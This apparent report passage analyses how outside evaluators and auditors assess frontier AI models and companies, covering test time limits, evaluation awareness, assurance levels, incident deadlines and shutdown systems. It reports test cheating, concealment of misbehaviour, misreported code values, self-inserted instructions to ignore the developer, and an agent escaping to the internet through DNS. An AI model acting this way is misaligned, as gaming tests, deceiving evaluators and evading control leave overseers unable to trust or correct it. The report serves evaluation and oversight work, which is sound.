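GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem. METR detected more cheating by it than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

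| Treatment of runs in which the model tried to cheat | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

None of these treatments is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have done the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving the runs out removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which matter most for a model this strong. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

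More runs of the same tasks would not settle which treatment to use. More time might help, since METR could close the loopholes and reword the instructions, which it believes affect how often a model cheats. It would also need longer tasks, which are slow to make because people have to do them first. Timing three people on each of ten 200-hour tasks would take 6,000 expert hours, or almost three years of full-time work for one person. Evaluators can do most of this work before they receive the model, so how much they learn in three weeks depends heavily on what they have already prepared.

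METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based this on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. The trend is weak support, because one purpose of testing a new model is to find out whether it has departed from the trend.

### Relying more on the developer

Earlier that month METR (2026) had tried to get a quick upper limit on the abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by running it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model completed some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests, so METR could not set a limit. METR thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model chose poor measures of success in a more open-ended research task. METR said it would need more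 time, more tests and more information from Anthropic to give a more confident answer.

METR (2026) had much more information when it assessed Mythos 5.1 in September. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made a staff member available for an interview. METR relied mainly on this material and on what it knew about earlier models. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, with access to the model's reasoning, but used the results only as a supplement.

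The tests for Opus 5.5 later that month included a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, with added constraints. This is closer to AI research than most software tasks, but it still has a clear score. Another test, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, covers conceptual reasoning, where right answers are harder to check. Anthropic had concluded that AI was not yet causing a sustained doubling of its pace of development, and said the outside testing was consistent with this. METR said it had not set out to verify whether Anthropic was complying with its own safety policy, or to assess the model's alignment.

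Evaluators have good reason to add tests of judgement. In METR's November 2026 update of its measurements, METR staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Programming tasks alone would have missed these weaknesses. But people have to score tests of judgement, so expert hours limit how many results an evaluator can collect in a given period. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

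An outside evaluation is less independent when it relies mostly on the developer's figures instead of the evaluator's own tests. The developers also had some control over what METR published. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol report, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries before METR signed off on them. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

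### Why a short test can understate ability

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Evaluators can give the model more attempts, more computing power, better tools and instructions, or extra training. If they skip this work, the model may fail at tasks it is capable of doing.

The number of attempts alone can change the result. ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, failed all 16 attempts at an OpenAI exercise in gaining higher access rights on a network. When OpenAI gave the same system 30 attempts during its tests for GPT-5, it succeeded once. A system that succeeds one time in 30 will fail 16 times in a row 58% of the time, so the first result was unsurprising. No successes in 16 attempts rules out only success rates above about 17%. At a one-in-30 success rate, an attacker who can make 100 attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding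 at least once.

The length of each attempt also matters. The main GPT-5 reasoning model never completed this exercise without help, but the smaller GPT-5-thinking-mini did so twice. OpenAI thinks this is probably because the larger model typically stopped sooner. If so, its failures were partly due to how long it worked, not only to what it could do. When OpenAI gave the models hints, the larger one sometimes completed this exercise and one other, and the smaller one completed this exercise consistently.

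Long attempts also use up calendar time. In MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning contests, OpenAI normally gives an agent 24 hours for each attempt and in some experiments up to 100 hours. If each attempt builds on the result of the last, an evaluator could finish only one 100-hour attempt in a week. In three weeks, the evaluator could finish five, with almost no time between them to study the results. Running attempts in parallel would increase their number without allowing more rounds of improvement.

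Training the model can reveal still more, as it did with Oak in the UK institute's sandbagging game, but an evaluator who can only send prompts cannot do it. After GPT-5, METR expected evaluators to need stronger elicitation of this kind as models approached dangerous levels of ability.

### How long evaluators get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, when it had previously given them months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. METR's work on GPT-5 supports part of that reply, since an AI monitor reviewed hundreds of runs, which would have taken a person weeks. Automation speeds up existing tests, but it helps much less when an evaluator has to work out why a model failed or invent a new test.

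In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found that access periods varied widely, with about a week for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the Future of Life Institute, the longest continuous access before release was between two and three weeks at OpenAI, between three and five at Google DeepMind, and more than five at xAI. Other evaluators may have had much less time. Google DeepMind and xAI also limited how many requests evaluators could send, so an evaluator with five weeks of access may be able to do fewer runs than another could do in one week.

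Charnock and colleagues classify an evaluation period of up to three weeks as short, which is long enough to find obvious weaknesses with existing benchmarks and basic prompting but usually too short for purpose-built tests. They assume staffing stays constant, so a longer period also means more expert hours. A developer may therefore gain little by extending the deadline for an evaluator with no spare staff.

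The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3.4 of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, requires developers to allow enough time to design or adapt, debug, run and analyse the tests. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most serious risks and methods. That is four calendar weeks, twice what METR had for Opus 5.5. Because the figure is an example and not a fixed minimum, a developer could argue that a familiar test needs less time or that an unfamiliar one needs more.

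The same appendix requires enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineering help to find faults that make a model look weaker than it is. Under Appendix 3.2, evaluators must be at least as good at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model. These requirements apply to a developer's own evaluation teams. Appendix 3.5 extends the provision on time and resources to independent evaluators. A developer can go without outside evaluators if the model is similarly safe to one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and could not find qualified ones.

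Longer access can delay a release, and the developer may keep changing the model while the evaluators work. METR (2026) published its summary for Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, but the observations in it dated from 23 September and concerned an early snapshot. An evaluator who spends four weeks on one snapshot may need another short check to find out whether the conclusions still apply to the version customers will get.

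### Models that recognise the test

Adding weeks to an evaluation does little to address evaluation awareness, which is when a model recognises that it may be being tested. METR saw signs of this in GPT-5, which sometimes changed its approach depending on the kind of test it thought it was taking. In one run it correctly named the METR task it was working on, but in others it guessed the wrong test or the wrong organisation.

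Later models appear to suspect tests far more often. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Earlier that year, Anthropic's internal measurement for Mythos Preview was 29% of transcripts. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the methods differ.

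*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the forum writer cheema (2026), reports that Anthropic found evaluation awareness in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. An investigator examined the model's internal activations during each transcript, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A transcript counted only if it scored 6 or more, which required a link between the model's awareness and something it chose to do. A model that wonders whether it is being tested and then carries on as normal would therefore add to AISI's figure but not to Anthropic's.

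Neither figure measures how much worse the model would behave if it did not suspect a test. On cheema's reading, Anthropic's system card gives little or no estimate of this difference, or even of whether suspecting a test makes the model behave better or worse.

A small experiment by another forum writer suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment designed to tempt it. Adding one line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut this to 7%. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the result very tentative because the work took a couple of days and this comparison used a single environment. If the result holds, an evaluator whose test is recognisable as a test could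 run it for another month and get a more precise estimate of how often the model cheats when it knows it is being tested, but would not learn how often it cheats otherwise.

Reading the transcripts closely also changed peralice's view of the model. Fable 5.2 had almost no recorded cheating in most environments, but in the few runs that the automatic graders flagged, it had misreported the numbers its code used, in ways that changed what the solution did. These flags looked like false alarms at first, and someone who checked only the model's explanations would have cleared it.

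### Questions that testing before release cannot answer

METR argues that evaluation just before release comes too late for some risks. A model that can sabotage research or escape control is dangerous as soon as the developer's staff start using it, and a thief can steal its weights before any customer has access. METR noted that if it had found such risks in GPT-5, the best time to act would have passed before it received the model. The Future of Life Institute records that OpenAI's outside tests finished after the model was in broad use inside the company. Any warning from a longer evaluation that started at the same point would have come even later. METR proposes assessing models before or during training, or leaving a margin in each assessment that covers the next stage of development. Anthropic tried to address the same problem internally with a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before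 staff used it.

METR's second argument concerns models that learn to hide their misbehaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, which METR found reassuring in one respect, because if OpenAI's monitoring caught these faults, it would probably also catch worse ones, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR gave OpenAI credit for not training the model to make its written reasoning look good, for monitoring the model's use inside the company, and for sharing incidents. But catching a fault only helps if someone acts on it, and the day after METR published its report, OpenAI's staff let the agents' message-board run continue despite an alarm.

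METR would be more worried by a future model that showed far fewer of these faults. Its developer might have fixed them, or training might have taught the model to avoid getting caught. OpenAI had already reported cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Test results would look clean whether the faults were fixed or hidden, so an evaluator would have to examine how training changed the model and what the company's monitors had caught or missed along the way. METR says this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which more weeks of prompting the model would not provide.

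## Several months: assessing a whole company

In two exercises in 2026, METR got some of the internal access that it says evaluators need. The first was a pilot study of four companies in February and March. The second, from August to October, investigated whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

### Four companies in two months

Before the pilot, METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) described work on capabilities, monitoring and risk assessment, meant to help companies and governments manage risk. The pilot covered Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and METR published the results in May as the Frontier Risk Report. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, who later investigated the Hugging Face attack, led the work. They asked what newly trained models could do without being caught inside the companies that built them, before anyone outside knew the models existed.

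According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded from the pilot that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments". In these, AI agents would run on a small scale without permission to pursue their own aims, such as getting more computing power. A researcher METR placed inside Anthropic also found several weaknesses in the company's safeguards.

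An evaluator can measure a model's means by giving it tasks, as in the previous section. Opportunity depends on the company, including what its agents can reach and how closely staff watch them, so the same model might have an opportunity at one company and none at another. The pilot's conclusion is a presence claim, not an estimate of how often a rogue deployment would happen. The July attack on Hugging Face showed that OpenAI's agents had the opportunity, though they were trying to fool a scoring system, not to gain computing power.

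### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The second exercise took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly 1,100 expert hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the team saw staff surveys and results for unreleased models, but did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

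The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast that number rose in two periods:

acceleration = (points gained per month since October 2025) / (points gained per month from March 2024 to October 2025)

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, meaning that Anthropic had made about two years' progress, at the old pace, in one year. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

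Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most but not all of the staff who did the work agreed.

### Findings that no single model could supply

Testing one model shows how capable it is, but measuring acceleration requires comparable results for many models over at least two periods. Access to the company's unreleased models also helps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had not lastingly changed. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.) He thinks the internal models rule out that argument.

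METR needed company records to investigate what caused the acceleration. Using data on training compute, it concluded with confidence that faster growth in compute was not the explanation. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, this guess implies that other factors alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times the old rate.

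Staff interviews helped show what the AI was contributing. METR reported that the AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, but researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon be able to. Benchmark scores would not have shown this, because they measure the finished model, not who built it.

Interviews and surveys have weaknesses too. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey. METR said the sample size and question framing made the survey weak evidence of the overall risk, and that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In the later assessment, METR could at least compare what staff said with measurements.

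It could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also said that the overall speedup might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

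The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats dramatic acceleration as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the warning threshold. METR could not determine whether they had, because its margin of error extends from well below two to well above it.

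### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. The removed material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of what it could and could not discuss.

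Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on much of this. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders cannot check the analysis behind that finding. Mowshowitz infers that the full case is stronger than the one METR could publish. This may be so, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to read it. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which counts in favour of the result.

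### Right about the part, wrong about the company

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors, argues that auditors should assess companies, not just models. It uses the term "abstraction error" for examining one part correctly and then drawing a conclusion about the whole. It describes four ways this can happen, most of which are illustrated by earlier cases in this report.

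Portfolio blindness means judging a company by its most visible system. Developers also run research models, special versions for customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Most of the agents that used the unauthorised message board at OpenAI ran on a model the company never intended to release, so an audit of its public models would have missed them.

Configuration drift means that the settings around a model change after the audit or already differ from those the auditor tested. If an auditor had approved Grok a week before its old instructions returned in July 2025, the approval would have been correct when given but would not have applied after the change.

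A system can also be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still contribute to harm when it takes many steps with tools or works alongside other agents. Conversely, strong controls can make a model with worrying tendencies fairly safe to use.

The last error concerns security. A company may protect its public service well but leave its weights or training systems exposed, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the public service's safeguards. According to the proposal, at least two leading AI companies have already had research secrets stolen.

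A company-wide assessment can also mistake one measure for the whole. METR's estimate covers benchmark scores on tasks with clear answers, and METR says the link to wider real-world ability is uncertain. The estimate therefore doesn't establish that all of Anthropic's research has doubled in speed.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Financial auditors have long distinguished between degrees of confidence, one of which is called limited assurance. Outside accountants provide it when they review a company's quarterly figures. They mainly question managers and look for numbers that do not make sense, then report that nothing they saw suggests the accounts are materially wrong, meaning wrong enough to affect the decisions of someone relying on them.

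For a full annual audit, auditors also check samples of transactions against documents and ask banks and customers to confirm what the company has recorded. They can then state an opinion that the accounts are fair in all material respects. This opinion gives reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, because auditors work from samples and managers may conspire to deceive them.

The proposal adapts this idea into four AI Assurance Levels. Its authors call their cost estimates very uncertain.

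| | Level 1: limited | Level 2: moderate | Level 3: high | Level 4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months, at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Inputs and outputs of several model versions, with safety filters on or off; some documents and interviews | Some model internals; samples of training logs; records of computing use and decisions; interviews across departments | All weights and training data; the right to examine any process; continuous monitoring | Tamper-evident logs throughout; several independent teams; inspections at short notice |
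| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safety measures | Carelessness; cherry-picked test results; failure to follow stated policies in the areas examined | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs |
| Cannot detect | Abilities that take skilled elicitation to reveal; undisclosed systems; intentional concealment | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | Tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware suppliers | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |
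| Example conclusion | Three weeks of tests gave no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | The auditors repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Computing records show no secret training run above an agreed size | Hardware checks confirm that the company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat |
| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |

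The example for level 1 has the same negative form as an accountant's review. At level 2, auditors start to check the company's claims themselves, but they still assume that it is not actively deceiving them. Only a level 4 conclusion would be meant to convince someone who expects the company to cheat whenever it can. The proposal compares level 4 to verifying an arms treaty.

It recommends level 1 for all of the most capable AI systems and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The comparison with finance is limited because accountants check accounts against detailed, shared rules, while AI auditors have yet to agree on what counts as a material fault in an AI company. The proposal acknowledges that AI auditing also needs meaningful standards. Until auditors agree on them, two auditors could see the same evidence at the same level and reach different verdicts.

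### How quickly the conclusions go out of date

A longer audit covers more of the company, but its earliest evidence is older when it ends. Suppose changes that would overturn a given finding happen at random, once every ten weeks on average. The chance that the finding still holds after t weeks is then e^(−t/10). A finding from the first day of a three-week audit would have a 74% chance of still being true on the last day, compared with 33% in an eleven-week audit. During METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, the company released at least two new models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

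Publication takes more time. METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic's models of 15 July, 16 weeks earlier, might have crossed the warning threshold. If progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, Anthropic advanced as far in those 16 weeks as it previously would have in 30. Audits therefore go out of date sooner as development speeds up, even if they take no longer to complete.

Staying longer would not have made METR's estimate much more precise either. The statistical error in a growth rate depends mainly on how long a period the data cover. If results arrive at regular intervals and are equally noisy, the error is inversely proportional to the length of that period raised to the power 1.5. METR had about a year of results since October 2025, so another 11 weeks would have cut the error in the recent rate by about a quarter. Another year would have cut it by almost two-thirds, but the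 result would be an average over two years in which the pace might have changed again. Even with more data, METR would still have to choose which benchmarks and developers to include.

Old findings can still be useful. In June, METR used the Frontier Risk Report as background for its quick evaluation of Mythos 5. METR could not rely on its earlier results alone, because the new model generally did better on hard software tasks than the early version of Mythos Preview it had tested.

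The proposal is to check each part of a company as often as that part changes. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters, such as safety culture and how the company makes decisions, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and software would continuously monitor whatever changes fastest, such as settings and the model's answers. Each finding would list the conditions it depends on and would lapse when one of them no longer held.

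The repeated fixed tests described earlier can already do part of this, detecting a changed model behind a public endpoint for a few dollars a year. But a person has to decide whether the change overturns an audit's findings, and the tests don't cover systems that only staff can use. An auditor watching internal systems would need the company's permission to be there permanently. One benefit would be that alarms would also reach someone outside the company. In June 2026, only OpenAI's own staff could act on the alarm about the agents' message board.

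### Dependence on the company's goodwill

A longer, deeper audit gives the company more chances to limit it. Midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion on the matter. METR reported this but had no power to insist on the check. A financial auditor who cannot get important evidence has to qualify the opinion or decline to give one, and *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that AI auditors likewise count an unjustified refusal against the company.

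METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the person's work. The proposal would go further and require waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and their auditors.

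The terms seem to be improving. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it made no redactions. For the November assessment, METR had much more data and the right to say when its findings depended on something Anthropic had removed.

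Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the new arrangement as "employee-like access". The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. It therefore wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, and has signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

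Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if there would have been no report otherwise. He also wants the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version. A subpoena would let Congress see evidence that METR can't publish, without relying on Anthropic's goodwill. But it might also make companies more reluctant to let evaluators in, or to write down frank estimates like the ones in Anthropic's private August report.

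### What companies and auditors have tried

Level 1 is now fairly common. The pre-release outside evaluations described in the previous section are roughly of this kind, though some were shorter than the proposal calls for. METR's work at Anthropic came close to level 2 in its length and its use of interviews and internal records, but it concentrated on one question rather than the company's risks as a whole. The pilot covered more companies and a broader danger in less time. These exercises show that parts of the proposal can work in practice, but they are not an independent test of it, because *Frontier AI Auditing* has three METR employees among its co-authors.

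METR now proposes that developers work with it on three analyses. The first would examine internal incidents and whether training hides evidence of worse faults, the second would assess whether a company's agents could do serious harm without getting caught, and the third would measure how much AI speeds up research. METR has already done some work similar to the last two. The pilot examined what agents could do without getting caught, and the assessment of Anthropic measured AI's effect on the pace of research.

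Some methods from the higher levels have had small trials. The proposal recommends comparing a company's public and private documents to detect selective disclosure, and METR's comparison of the two August reports produced a significant finding. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software that lets an evaluator work on a model while each side keeps its secrets from the other, but only on small systems not in real use.

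Levels 3 and 4 remain plans. In January the proposal called level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible, and estimated that with heavy investment level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027. Both depend on compute accounting, which means tracking a company's chip use closely enough to notice a large undisclosed training run. The check that Anthropic dropped, of how it divided computing power between two kinds of work, was much simpler.

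## Choosing the depth of a check under a deadline

METR needed eleven weeks to study one question at Anthropic, but a developer whose model has just caused serious harm may have to tell the authorities within two days. Incident-reporting rules allow for this by requiring developers to report what happened first and explain why later. Developers can therefore meet the deadline with a short check, provided they say what they do not yet know.

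### Reporting deadlines

The Code of Practice published by the European Commission suggests 20 business days for most evaluations before release and sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. California's SB 53 is already in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In March 2026 New York's governor signed amendments that brought the act closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But New York kept its 72-hour deadline, according to another law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. California's times below come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

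| Rules | Event | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death is imminent |
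| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

In the EU, the reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. In California, it runs from when the developer discovers the incident. In New York, before the amendments, it ran from when the developer determined that an incident had occurred. If that is still the rule, a developer that takes a week to decide has ten days in practice. New York's Department of Financial Services can write more detailed rules, and the law firm Davis Polk notes that the department may approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for these reports.

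According to the insurance publisher IRMI, a New York report needs only four things: the date, why the event counts as a critical safety incident, a short plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally at the time. SB 53 requires the same four. The first EU report must also cover the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its role, the developer's response, and anything the authorities should do. The developer answers to the best of its knowledge and records what it cannot yet supply.

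Under the EU Code, the developer can submit the root-cause analysis later, along with any data on related near misses. It updates its report at least every four weeks while the incident is open, and sends a final version within 60 days of resolving it. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures, so there is no fixed deadline for identifying the cause.

Suppose all three sets of rules had applied to the attack on Hugging Face, with deadlines counted from 20 July, when OpenAI linked the suspicious activity to that company. The first reports would have been due on 23 July in New York, 25 July in the EU and 4 August in California. None of them could have explained the attack reliably, because the outside investigators arrived on 29 July and on 4 August still did not know that they had only about 30% of the relevant records. The EU's first four-week update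 would have been due on 22 August, six days after the investigators finished their last visit.

OpenAI has also set itself deadlines for telling the public when its models misbehave. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company allows six business days for a case that is ready to publish and 12 for one that needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving other organisations, take longer, though OpenAI may issue a first notice before it finishes investigating. It announced these deadlines in September 2026 together with six incidents, the earliest from October 2025.

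### The order of work after an incident

SP 800-61 is a widely used guide to computer-security incidents from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Revision 3, published in April 2025, covers containing an incident, protecting the integrity of the records and finding the root cause, but leaves the detailed procedure to each organisation. For an AI system, a sensible order is to contain the fault, preserve the evidence, identify what changed and then explain it.

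Containment comes first because the harm continues while people investigate. The operator doesn't need to know the cause to switch the system off, remove a tool, revoke login credentials or restore an older version. If the alarm is false, the result is usually a short interruption. In July 2025, xAI left Grok running for at least three hours after staff noticed its antisemitic posts.

Containment can destroy evidence. Restarting a server clears its memory, and restoring old settings may overwrite the faulty ones. Before containing the system, the operator should copy whatever can be copied in seconds, and should already have arranged for the rest to be saved automatically. The EU Code warns that incident information is often "dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer hears of the incident, and tells developers to keep incident records for at least five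 years. The most useful evidence includes the settings, the full text sent to the model, and transcripts that record the time of every action. The operator should also keep a secured copy of the weights. The Hugging Face investigators had to estimate when actions happened, and could not run experiments on the model mainly responsible.

The operator runs a configuration diff to identify what changed. The diff should also cover text that the model wrote for itself. An agent on a long task may summarise its progress so that it can continue when the earlier text no longer fits in its context window. Fried and Sabin describe an unreleased OpenAI model that inserted instructions into its own summaries, including one to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. Comparing only the developer's settings would have missed these instructions because the developer had not written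 them.

Explaining the cause comes last because early explanations are often wrong. The prompt line that outsiders blamed for Grok's behaviour in July 2025 was not among the three lines that xAI later named. Investigators can safely say in a first report that the bad answers stopped when the company restored the previous version, but they need the results of removal tests before they can say which line caused them.

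### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, the developer gives a new version to a small share of users, watches for problems, and increases the share in steps. Rollback means returning everyone to the previous version. With both, the developer makes several small decisions instead of one large one and can reverse most of them.

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day and a new version fails badly in one conversation in 10,000. If the developer gives the new version 1% of the traffic, it will fail badly about ten times on the first day. Monitoring that catches half of these failures has a 99% chance of raising at least one alarm. A full release would cause about 1,000 failures that day.

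A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations would almost certainly go undetected in this first stage. After the full release it would happen about once a day, so the monitoring has to continue.

Slow harm, like the effect Ibrahim and colleagues found over three weeks of flattery, can also go undetected in the first stage of a staged release if that stage is short. To catch it, a developer has to run that stage for weeks and ask users the right questions.

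Rollback also has to be possible. A developer cannot recall weights that the public has downloaded, or retrieve data that an agent has sent to a stranger. The older version may have the same fault, as OpenAI's March 2025 update to GPT-4o apparently did. Even a straightforward rollback takes time. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the March version, and a company that has never rehearsed the procedure may need longer.

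### OpenAI's gates since the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) applies the same idea before release. It divides a model's life into research, staff use and outside release, and both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026, in Japanese) describes the stages in more detail.

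| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections | Evidence needed to enter the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers with no live internet | Isolation and monitoring | None from an earlier stage |
| Staff use | The internet, staff messages, source code and internal systems | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring | Tests of alignment and of whether monitors can detect unsafe actions, including replays of past coding sessions |
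| Outside release | The public, including people trying to misuse it | Alignment, automatic filters and investigation after the event | More safety tests, a review of alerts from staff use, and outside testing of the most capable models |

OpenAI relies mainly on isolation during research because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It does not claim that escape is impossible, and it keeps testing the isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

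If isolation fails, OpenAI can stop a research job through a central system. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The delay occurs because servers briefly store their permission to run, and the company is trying to eliminate the delay. The system works even if researchers have not built a stop function into their programs, and the models also stop if Control Room fails.

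A large group of agents can still do a lot in thirty-five seconds. OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work together on Navier–Stokes, a famous math problem. If each agent in a group that size acts once every ten seconds, the group will take 35,000 more actions before it stops.

Deciding to stop an AI system can take much longer than stopping it. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training exploited a mistake in the settings of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the job only after two and a half hours. A faster way to stop the job would have done little to shorten the two hours or more between the start of the review and the halt. OpenAI's monitoring now pauses a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the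 internet, so a person no longer has to make that decision for this one kind of event.

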